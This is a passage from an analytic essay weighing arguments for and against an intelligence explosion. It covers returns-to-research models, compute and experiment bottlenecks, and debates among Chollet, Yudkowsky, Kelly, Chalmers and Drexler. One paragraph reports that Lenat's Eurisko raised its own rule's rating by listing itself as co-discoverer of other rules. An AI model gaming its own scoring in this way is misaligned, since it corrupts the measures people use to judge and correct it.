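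The link between computing power and intelligence also looks weak. Thorstad cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each area, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

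But whether growth is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises in a straight line while its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. Thorstad's evidence does refute the argument that hardware growth alone implies an intelligence explosion. But an explosion depends on how much faster AI research would go if the researchers were 400 points better at it, and his evidence doesn't measure that.

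Hardware progress also faces limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agreed that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he expected there to be enough energy for many generations of machines first. Limits on making hardware also wouldn't prevent a software explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson (2025), examines that possibility, assuming that the amount of hardware stays constant. But there is presumably some limit to how efficiently software can use a given chip.

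Thorstad's argument that good ideas get harder to find is more troublesome. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15%. Replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't solve this, because the easiest ideas would still be gone.

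However, unlike new drugs or wheat, AI systems could do the research that improves them. If they do, each success adds to the research effort. Discoveries still get harder to make, so an explosion depends on whether the research effort grows fast enough to make up for the added difficulty.

### When feedback outruns difficulty

Economists have a simple way to compare these two effects. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how efficiently it turns computing power into capability, and let S be the research effort. Suppose that the growth rate of A is

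g = S^λ × A^(−β)

The two exponents describe how research works:

- λ is how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because they get in each other's way or repeat each other's work.
- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, each doubling of A takes as much work as the last. The larger β is, the more the difficulty rises.

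Now let AI do the research, so that effort rises in step with the software. Then S can be replaced by A, and the growth rate is

g = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller, because each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Economists usually express this comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. Growth accelerates only if r is above 1.

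For example, set λ at 0.6 and suppose that the first doubling takes a year:

| β | r | Time for second doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.87 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.15 years | 20 years | 101 years |

In the top row, the formula reaches infinity after about 7.7 years, so at some point it must stop describing anything real. In the bottom row, growth keeps slowing, but the software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in twenty years. Chalmers's "soon after" allows for decades, so slowing growth could still satisfy his amplification premise if efficiency gains of this size would be enough for superintelligence.

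Bostrom's 1/I assumption amounts to setting β at 0, so that improvements never get harder in percentage terms. Thorstad is right to reject this, but an accelerating feedback loop requires only that β be less than λ. Showing that ideas get harder to find therefore doesn't settle whether there will be an explosion. By the same reasoning, Good was wrong to say "unquestionably". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of him in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, noting that even AI that could do all AI research might not produce an explosion if returns diminished fast enough.

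### Estimates of the returns to research

If a technology has been growing at a steady percentage rate, growth in research effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of further progress. r is therefore the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the research effort, with both rates continuously compounded.

From 1971 to 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. That gives chips a surprisingly high r of about 5, so Thorstad's favourite example of diminishing returns is well above the threshold. It produced no explosion because people were doing the research, and the number of chip engineers didn't double whenever the number of transistors did.

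The evidence on software is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and Eth and Davidson as finding that software and AI algorithms, like chips and crops, don't keep accelerating when research effort stays constant. This means β is above 0, but we can't tell from this whether r is above 1, which depends on what happens when AI adds to the effort.

Estimating r for AI requires knowing how fast the software improves and how fast the effort grows, and researchers disagree about both. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3, 3.5 or 10 a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue for smaller gains in the initial training stage, about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. As for effort, staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold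 a year, and the total supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

Suppose a third of research spending goes on people, whose numbers grow 2.5-fold a year, and the rest on chips, which grow 3.3-fold. Weighted by spending, research effort triples each year. If software efficiency also triples, r is almost exactly 1. If efficiency grows tenfold, r is about 2.1, and if it grows only 1.5-fold, r is about 0.4. These estimates range from a rapid explosion to progress that clearly fizzles out, so nobody should be very confident about which side of the threshold we are on.

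The derivation assumed that research effort rises in step with the software, but software that is twice as efficient may not make AI researchers twice as productive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by two other quantities: how much more capable an AI model becomes when its software improves, and how much more research gets done when the model becomes more capable. The product has to exceed 1 for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

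They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, a single scale on which GPT-4 scores about 126. Their figures imply that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Acceleration would sustain itself if each point raised research productivity by at least 15%, because 4.5 such increases nearly double it. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research productivity only about 1.5-fold, which gives the feedback roughly 60% of the strength it would need to sustain acceleration.

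This is the most direct test of the amplification premise so far, and it suggests that AI progress in 2026 isn't yet self-sustaining. But the margin is small compared with the uncertainty. The 9% depends on people's reports of their own productivity, and the authors think it has been rising. Two of them call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft in a note published by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They also say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

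### Computing power and other bottlenecks

Thorstad's remaining reason is that one bottleneck can hold up a whole process. Suppose machines can speed up nine-tenths of the work in AI research but not the other tenth. If they do their part a hundred times faster, the whole job takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the original time, so it goes about nine times faster. Even if their part took no time, the job would go only ten times faster.

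A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, and the last tenth might eventually speed up too. But the example shows how an acceleration could begin and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". AI might quickly perfect the parts of training that are easy to check, such as the low-level code that runs on chips. If that code is already 50% as efficient as possible, though, it can only improve by a factor of two. Further progress would then depend on harder problems, such as finding better model architectures, where AI might help less.

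The most obvious bottleneck is computing power for experiments, because AI researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its products and the rest for experiments and similar work. A million automated researchers with the same chips as before might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

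How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. At one extreme, every new idea requires a fixed amount of computing power to test, so extra researchers add nothing once the chips are busy. At the other, better researchers can choose more informative experiments or learn as much from smaller ones, so progress can accelerate on existing chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate which is closer to the truth from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. If a company can easily replace one with the other, it should shift its spending toward whichever becomes cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the results as inconclusive.

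Past progress can't easily settle the question, because companies were adding chips and researchers at the same time. Gundlach and colleagues found that software improves faster for large models than for small ones, so some improvements may only help with more computing power. If so, software would probably progress more slowly once the supply of chips stopped growing, and estimates of r from years of rapid hardware growth would be too high to apply to a software-only explosion.

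A large number of AI researchers might also get in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress only about 63 times as fast. *Lossy self-improvement*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts a similar problem, with more loss and repetition as people put more agents to work, and progress that looks more linear than exponential. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 Epoch AI report on the same problem by Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors. According to the report's title, limits on working in parallel could delay a Singularity even after machines have taken over research. Such a delay wouldn't refute the prediction, because progress can accelerate even with a low λ if β is lower still.

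Money can relieve some bottlenecks. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that these revenue loops add to the software loop, so progress can accelerate even if neither is strong enough alone. For example, if the software loop has 60% of the necessary strength and the revenue loops contribute another 50%, the total is 110%, which is enough. But an explosion that relied on the revenue loops would have to wait for new factories and power stations.

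In its note, METR considers possible shortages of data, computing power and experiments, and finds the evidence for each less than overwhelming. That seems reasonable given what has been measured so far. This evidence gives Thorstad less support than he wants for his inference that growth in machine intelligence will slow down because growth generally meets obstacles. It also doesn't give defenders of the explosion hypothesis evidence that the obstacles are weak.

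Even a strong loop might improve only some abilities. Chalmers called this a correlation obstacle, in which skill at programming might explode without bringing much skill at science, war or making peace. Cunningham and colleagues similarly describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while its wider usefulness grows slowly. Chalmers expected enough abilities to rise together for an explosion to be interesting, but left open how closely they were connected. If the connection were weak, machines could pass his proportionality test for design ability and still fall short of superintelligence.

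### Whether AI progress is speeding up

Progress did speed up in the mid-2020s. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, using data up to December 2025, found that the best score on Epoch's index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year instead of 8. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) also found a speed-up. METR measures the length of task that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. This length doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected some of the recent values downwards by up to 20%, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest part of this trend is hard to interpret.

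If feedback were already causing an explosion, the pace should keep increasing, but it hasn't on Epoch AI's index. Data up to 1 September 2026 show a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to the earlier figure of 15. So far, the pace seems to have changed once and then stayed fairly steady for two years.

Steady progress on this index is still very fast. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each extra point takes the same *percentage* increase in computing power or software efficiency, so a straight line on the index represents exponential growth in these inputs. People who predict "linear" and "exponential" progress might therefore be describing the same trend.

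The growth of ordinary inputs could account for the current pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If software efficiency also triples each year, the two together should add about 16 to 18 points a year to the index, slightly more than the actual increase. This check is rough, because data on training since 2024 are scarce and AI may already have caused some of the improvement in software. Still, the index shows no clear sign of extra acceleration from AI improving itself.

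Cunningham and colleagues note that shortages of electricity or capital could slow the growth of computing power, which would slow AI progress if nothing else changed. Slower growth in computing power would also make feedback easier to detect. If companies added chips more slowly but the index began to climb faster each year, the added chips could not explain the acceleration, and AI's improvements to its own software would be a much more likely cause.

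## Whether intelligence can grow without new experience of the world

Machines that design better machines might be limited by a shortage of experience as well as a shortage of chips. Some critics think that intelligence depends on a body, surroundings, a culture and a long series of experiments, and that rewriting a program improves none of these.

François Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, made this case in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He described the idea he was attacking in a clip from the AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*. Building a general AI is itself a problem, so a general AI might solve it better than we can, and then do so again. His argument against it has four premises and a conclusion:

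1. Intelligence is situational. A brain works only as part of a system that includes a body, an upbringing, an environment and particular problems to solve.
2. The environment therefore limits what a mind can achieve, however good the brain is.
3. Most human problem-solving ability lies in civilisation, in things like books, computers and science, and not in individual brains.
4. Systems that already improve themselves, such as science, progress at a roughly linear pace.
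5. So AI that helps to design AI will continue civilisation's steady progress and won't set off an explosion.

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He was only trying to show that Chollet's arguments fail, so even if all his rebuttals are correct, an explosion might still be impossible for some other reason.

### How much experience a mind needs

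Chollet asked whether a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would ever learn to use eight limbs, or survive for more than a few days. He also claimed that children who grow up in the wild can no longer learn language when they return to society.

Yudkowsky replied that human children have always grown up around other people, so natural selection never favoured a brain that could develop without them. This doesn't show that engineers couldn't design such a brain. People have also learned to fly aeroplanes and walk on the Moon, although their brains evolved for neither.

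His more important reply is about quantity. Chollet's examples show that a mind needs *some* experience, but his conclusion requires that it need so much, or get it so slowly, that progress can't speed up. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with coin flips. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple formula for learning how biased a coin is. After M heads and N tails, it gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

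(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The rule starts at one half. After 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about two thirds. It can learn any fixed bias fairly well from a couple of hundred flips.

Now suppose the coin lands heads, tails, tails, repeating. Laplace's rule settles on a probability of about one third for heads, so it never predicts the next flip with confidence. A person soon notices the pattern and can then predict nearly every flip. The person learns much more than the rule does from the same flips, so there is no fixed amount of experience that every mind needs.

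Yudkowsky wins this exchange, but his favourite example, AlphaGo Zero teaching itself Go in three days, supports his case less than he suggests. The program had plenty of experience, which it got quickly because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, as nobody can yet do for a living cell. AlphaGo Zero shows that experience doesn't have to come from the physical world when the simulation is exact.

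### Geniuses and chimpanzees

Chollet supported his second premise by pointing to people with very high IQs. He argued that if the brain mattered most, they would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, but most of them live fairly ordinary lives. He wrote that a smart human raised in the jungle "is but a hairless ape," and that a gifted person 10,000 years ago would have known one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read.

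Yudkowsky thought the differences between people were too small to support this. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than anyone else's, or ten thousand times faster. He also couldn't have inherited a complicated new mental ability that other people lacked. Suppose such an ability needs ten genes, each found in half the population. Only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten (½¹⁰ is 1/1,024), which is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination. Yudkowsky added that the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that this doesn't show humans can't.

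He is right that we can't find the limits of intelligence by looking at the cleverest people. But the chimpanzee comparison partly supports Chollet, because humans of 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do and didn't build rockets either. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with things such as technological artefacts. People gained nearly all their techne long after they gained their intelligence.

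However, chimpanzees that grow up in human homes don't learn physics, so techne isn't enough without the right sort of brain. As Chollet says, a brilliant machine without tools or data might achieve very little. But an AI at a leading company would start with the internet, many computers and most of what people have written down, which is much more than a person in the jungle would have.

### One mind against a civilisation

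From his third premise, Chollet concluded that no individual could build a superhuman AI, because it takes billions of people accumulating knowledge over thousands of years. He argued that the resulting AIs could not develop AI greater than themselves either, "no more than any of us can."

Yudkowsky objected that this assumes no single agent can get much further than civilisation has on any problem, which is false for chess and Go. He also argued that people don't combine their thinking very efficiently, citing a game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who were led by four chess masters and discussed their moves in an online forum.

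The Kasparov game is weak evidence, because Kasparov had learned chess from other people's books and games. A better answer to Chollet is that the AI needn't work alone. If a company can run a million copies of a program that does research as well as a person, it has something like a scientific community, whose members can share what they learn much faster than people can. Even if Chollet is right that only civilisations build superhuman AI, an intelligence explosion could still happen in a civilisation made up mostly of machines.

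Chollet also wrote that our brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky found this startling. He imagined AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster but had to use ordinary computers. He guessed that their progress might be only 50 times faster because they would have to wait for experiments.

Even 50 is optimistic, because it requires everything except thinking to take up at most about 2% of the original time. Researchers who spend a week training a model to test an idea they had in an afternoon far exceed that share. Chollet's claim is still too strong, because someone has to choose the experiments and interpret the results.

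### Whether self-improving systems grow in straight lines

Chollet pointed out that many systems around us improve themselves. Better manufacturing robots can make better robots, larger empires can conquer more land, and richer investors can make more money. He argued that none of these grows explosively, because another part of the system becomes a bottleneck or something counteracts the growth. He thought physics had made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

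Yudkowsky correctly replied that anyone can refute the general claim by looking at a graph of world economic output. Output that grows by 3% a year doubles roughly every 23 years, and it keeps doubling only if people find ways around each shortage. Chollet's investor is also a poor example of linear growth, since £100 at 5% interest becomes about £13,000 after a century.

Science is a better example for Chollet. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that its recent progress had been linear, but he blamed human bureaucracies and didn't expect a single unified machine to have the same trouble. He gave no evidence for this, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would explain the slowdown on its own. Chollet is wrong that feedback can't produce exponential growth, but a defender of the Singularity can't assume that research by machines would escape whatever slowed research by people.

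### Chollet's later plans

Chollet has since started trying to build a system that improves itself. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he thinks the era of making models larger is over, and that he expects systems that adapt to new problems on their own. He discussed building intelligence from first principles in a March 2026 podcast interview, Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*. A machine-written summary by Summify, whose phrasing may not be Chollet's own, describes his laboratory, Ndea, as prioritising recursive self-improvement and aiming to remove people from the improvement loop.

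None of this commits him to an explosion. In his 2017 essay, he denied that recursive improvement is fast, not that it happens. But the plan is hard to reconcile with his claim that an AI, like an individual human, could not develop something greater than itself, because a loop without people would have to do that.

### Thinking and waiting

In the same year, the technology writer Kevin Kelly made a simpler objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (Kelly, 2017). He attacked "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Working out how cells age requires experiments, not just reading every existing paper and thinking hard. Many of those experiments give contradictory results and lead to more experiments, and none can run faster than the cell's metabolism. Kelly thought that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle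 collider.

The collider example goes too far, because existing data can contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. Yudkowsky listed protein folding among the problems a superhuman machine might solve. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, without new experiments. It got far more out of existing data than anyone had before, but it needed to learn from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had spent decades working out in laboratories.

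Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science a good deal and that simulations would help pick out promising ideas. But he argued that a simulation runs faster than the real process only because it leaves something out, and that people still have to test it against the real process, at the speed that process runs.

How serious this is depends on what the simulation leaves out. Astronomers can calculate where Mars will be in fifty years in a fraction of a second, because centuries of observation have shown that they can ignore nearly everything about Mars except its mass, position and speed. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what to ignore in a human body, so researchers can use a simulated patient to help choose which drug to try, but they can't yet do without real patients.

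### A proof and a drug

Suppose a project takes n attempts, one after another. Each attempt requires some thinking, which takes time h, and then a test, which takes time w. If a machine thinks s times as fast as people do, the project takes

n × (h/s + w)

Faster thinking reduces only the first term in the brackets. A mathematician looking for a proof can write it in a formal language and have a computer check that each line follows from earlier ones. But a company looking for a drug to prevent heart attacks has to give the drug to patients and see who is still healthy three years later. The numbers below are invented, for a machine that thinks 1,000 times as fast as people.

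| | Proof | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 5 |
| Thinking for each attempt | 1 week | 1 year |
| Test for each attempt | 1 minute | 3 years |
| Total time for people | About 2 years | 20 years |
| Total time for the machine | About 18 hours | 15 years and 2 days |
| Speed-up | About 900 times | 1.3 times |

Kelly's objection is therefore very strong for the drug but very weak for the proof. Mathematicians still have to decide which theorems are worth proving, but they can do that without waiting three years. Much of programming is like the proof, since its tests often take seconds.

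The defender can point to several ways to shorten the 15 years. A machine that chose better might pick the right drug first, so that n falls from five to one. The company could also test all five drugs at once, if it could find enough patients. Either way, the search takes about three years instead of 15. But if the failure of one drug teaches researchers how to design the next, they can't run all the trials at once. They might also look for an early sign of success, such as a change in the blood after six months, but they would first need long trials to show that the sign predicts fewer heart attacks.

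If the last trial has to show what happens to people after three years, no amount of intelligence can shorten it. Better thinking and more copies of an AI reduce the number of rounds of testing, and simulation can replace some of them, but the remaining rounds take their full time.

### Self-driving cars and the speed limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this reasoning to AI itself in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program related to AlphaGo Zero that learned chess and other games by playing itself. In both, better technology produces better data, which improves the technology again. AlphaZero became better than any human within a few hours, but developing the cars took more than two decades. Safety limited how much developers could expand each round of road testing,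 and therefore how quickly they could collect data. Narayanan and Kapoor expect "hard limits" of this kind wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people or organisations, from drug testing to economic policy.

In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra separates two delays in this argument. Developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want a system tested on them while it still makes mistakes.

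The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, disputes the comparison. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. On this view, self-driving cars took decades because the programs learned too little from each mile, and future programs may learn more.

The twenty hours don't include the sixteen or so years a teenager has already spent watching things move. Still, a program would have to gain that background only once, and developers could then copy it into every car. The reply is a good one about learning to drive, but it doesn't address how to prove that a car is safe. Suppose a serious accident happens once every million miles on average. To be 95% confident that a new car is at least that safe, a company needs about three million miles without a serious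 accident, however quickly the car learned. One car driving 100 miles a day would take 82 years, but 1,000 cars would take a month. Medical trials can't always be divided this way, since following three patients for one year each doesn't show what happens to a patient after three years.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that critics and defenders pay too much attention to intelligence. In a passage that AI Futures Project quotes, they write that AI's effects depend on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". People became powerful through their tools, and a very intelligent machine without access to money, laboratories or factories would have little power.

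This distinction makes their argument less relevant to an intelligence explosion than it first appears. They write that their case for slow impact would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. For example, factory owners took decades to benefit from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. But an AI company can use a new model to design the next one without waiting for other industries to adopt it. AI Futures Project makes this point and adds that companies with superintelligence could use it to get past other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy. That might shorten the wait for permission to start a drug trial, but not the trial itself.

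Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, don't expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems. They predict, for instance, that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections, since forecasters with simple tools can already extract nearly all the information in the available polls. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

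### What AI research has to wait for

Whether the need for experience would limit an intelligence explosion depends on whether designing AI is more like finding a proof, which takes reasoning, or testing a drug, which takes experiments. Kelly thought it would require many experiments and trial and error, and so far he has been right. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that AI models had until then improved only with external input such as training data.

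Most of those experiments happen entirely on computers, though, without patients or roads. A researcher changes a learning algorithm, trains a model and measures the result. A small test may take minutes and a large training run may take months. These delays are much longer than the minute in the proof example and mostly much shorter than the three years in the drug example. Faster chips can reduce them.

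The wait gets longer when the machine must be good at things outside computers. The essay *Lab vs. Life* contrasts a superintelligence that a company develops in relative isolation with one that improves through rough contact with real users. If developers want a machine that can run a business for a year, they may have to let some machines try it and see which businesses go bankrupt. A machine could become superhuman at mathematics, programming and much of AI design before anyone had finished the first of those tests.

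## Whether an intelligence explosion needs general human-level AI first

A machine could be superhuman at designing AI and still be unable to run a shop. If such a machine could set off an intelligence explosion, Boden's objection would lose much of its force, because she dismissed the Singularity on the ground that talk of it presupposes general human intelligence. "Presupposes" can mean at least three things here:

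- A requirement: no intelligence explosion could happen unless general human-level AI existed first, just as no fire can burn without oxygen.
- A premise: people who predict an explosion start their argument from general human-level AI. If it never arrives, their argument fails, but an explosion could still happen in some other way.
- A built-in assumption: "Anna's husband is late" assumes that Anna has a husband. If she doesn't, nobody is late or on time. Likewise, if machines never match general human intelligence, "the Singularity will be good for us" isn't about anything.

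Boden's sentence is best read as describing an assumption built into the definition of the Singularity. She told Oxford University Press what "talk of the Singularity" presupposes just after defining the Singularity as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. By that definition, anyone who talks about the Singularity assumes that machines will match human intelligence. She gave no argument that an intelligence explosion would be impossible unless they did.

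Her point is correct on this reading, but it is a weak objection to the Singularity. Talk of the Singularity assumes that machines will match us at some time, not that anybody was close in 2016. In 1900, people could already talk sensibly about landing on the Moon. A believer can also redefine the Singularity without mentioning general intelligence, by predicting that machines will take over AI design and improve it far faster than people could. To reject that prediction, a critic has to argue that it requires general human-level AI.

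Any intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence will produce human-level AI at some point. The dispute is over whether the explosion needs human-level AI to start.

### What Good's argument uses

Good's 1965 argument assumes general intelligence, since he defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. But his argument then uses only one of those activities, designing machines. If we redefine the machine as one that far surpasses people at designing machines, the rest of his argument is just as strong.

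Good had already published a version without the stronger premise in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), based on a lecture he gave at IBM. He wrote that once people had designed a machine that was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He didn't specify how good the machine had to be at design, or say that it needed any other ability.

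However, Good also suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore wanted people to keep working on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give everyone a chance to adapt. He seems to have been wrong about the critical size, since programs that do one job well have been useful for decades without leading to an intelligence explosion.

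### Chalmers's explosion without intelligence

Chalmers wrote that, in principle, a system much less intelligent than humans could start an intelligence explosion if it could design a significantly more intelligent system, which could then do the same. But he added that humans are the clearest example of a system with this capacity, and that it isn't obvious that anything less intelligent has it.

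Chalmers's theoretical example was the Gödel machine, a program proposed by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change would be an improvement. This requirement is hard to meet. Programmers can rarely prove that a change to a large program will make it more useful, so they try the change and see. In his reply to critics, Chalmers said it gave him pause that the implementation of Gödel machines lagged so far behind the theory.

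He also restated the whole argument in terms of two narrower capacities. G is a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability. H is something that we care about, such as skill at medical research. The restated argument requires three things:

1. People can create a system with more G than they have.
2. A system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G.
3. Any level of H will come with a high enough level of G.

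For example, suppose people have a programming ability of 100 and can create a program with an ability of 120. That program is 1.2 times as good as its creators, so it can create one at least 1.2 times as good as itself, with an ability of at least 144. The next has an ability of at least about 173. The 26th program is more than 100 times as good at programming as people are, and none of the 26 has to understand a joke or recognise a face. If the assumptions hold, G explodes without general human-level AI.

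The assumption about H is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't say how much G is needed to raise H. Suppose G is programming ability, H is skill at medical research, and H is the base-10 logarithm of G. If people score 2 on H, a machine with 100 times our medical skill must score 200, which requires a programming ability of 10²⁰⁰. If programming ability grows by 20% a generation, that takes about 2,500 generations, or 2,500 years at one generation a year. Medical skill would still explode in Chalmers's formal sense, which has no time limit.

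Chalmers had a better answer to the worry that increasing G might not increase H. The machines that design other systems don't need H themselves, as long as they can create systems that have it. The programmers who built AlphaGo could not have beaten Lee Sedol, but their program did. Similarly, a machine that knew little medicine might design a brilliant medical researcher. But it would still need data from patients, so an explosion in programming would probably spread quickly to subjects where practice is easy and slowly to the rest.

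### Seed AI

General human-level AI has to be both broad and at least as capable as humans. Chalmers's programmers could be far above human level without being broad, while Yudkowsky's "seed AI" is broad but starts below human level.

LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry defines seed AI as an artificial general intelligence that improves itself by rewriting its own source code, without human intervention. Such a system would probably begin with minimal intelligence and reach or pass the human level after many rounds of rewriting. In his own early account, Yudkowsky instead expected self-improvement to have large effects only after programmers had given the system a good deal of general intelligence. He denied that seed AI was a way around the problem of creating general intelligence.

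To keep improving itself, a program needs some understanding of what its parts are for. For example, an optimising compiler translates programs into instructions that a processor can run, and makes those programs run faster. Since the compiler is itself a program, engineers can run it on itself. This makes it faster but gives it no new ways to optimise, so running it on itself again changes nothing. Yudkowsky thought general intelligence was the best way to give a program the understanding it needs, though this intelligence needn't be human-level, because a program can make up for some lack of intelligence by working fast and never getting bored. He conceded that general intelligence might not be necessary, since evolution produced humans without having any.

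Other programs have improved themselves further than a compiler can, but then stalled. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, from around 1980, was a collection of rules of thumb, including rules for changing other rules. It designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament two years running. It also produced a rule that earned a very high rating by listing itself as a co-discoverer of other successful rules. Lenat had to weed out such failures by hand, and the program never reached runaway self-improvement.

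Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reported that attempts to build a system that could keep improving itself had failed consistently for half a century, and that the idea had become known as "the bootstrap fallacy". These failures are good evidence that a very weak system can't start an intelligence explosion, but much weaker evidence about the systems of 2026, which can write long programs and explain what the parts do. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveyed the types of self-improving software and the limits that computation places on them. But nobody has established how capable a system must be, between the level of Eurisko and that of a human engineer, for its improvement to sustain itself.

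### Many narrow systems

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether advanced AI would take the form of a single mind. He reasoned that AI systems perform tasks, and that the research and development that produces them is also a set of tasks, which people can automate piece by piece. Each automated piece speeds up the production of further AI systems, so technology improves recursively without any one machine rewriting itself.

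The result would be what Drexler called comprehensive AI services (CAIS). Suppose a hospital wants a program to read an unusual type of scan, and no such program exists. One service collects examples, another designs and trains a model, and a third tests it. None of these services has to be good at everything, but together they can produce a system for almost any task. Drexler wrote in a slide for a January 2019 workshop that the "C" in CAIS "does the work of 'G' in AGI" (*The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, 2019).

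In 2016, Boden saw many very narrow computer intelligences and concluded that the field was nowhere near a Singularity. Drexler saw similar systems as the parts from which people could build something with superhuman abilities. But he subtitled his report "Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence", so he kept generality and moved it from a single machine to a collection of machines. Someone still has to make that collection broad enough to produce whatever service people ask for.

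The largest AI models are also broader than Drexler's picture suggested, since one language model can translate, write programs and answer legal questions. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he wrote that his abstract model fitted reality "quite well", though the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. Companies often combine models with other programs and give each copy a separate job, as he expected. But they mostly start with a general model and specialise it, instead of assembling a general system from narrow ones.

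In Forethought's 2025 work, Eth and Davidson asked what would happen once AI systems could automate AI research and development. Such systems would need to be good at programming, mathematics and planning experiments, but not at nursing or roof repair, so they could fall well short of human-level AI.

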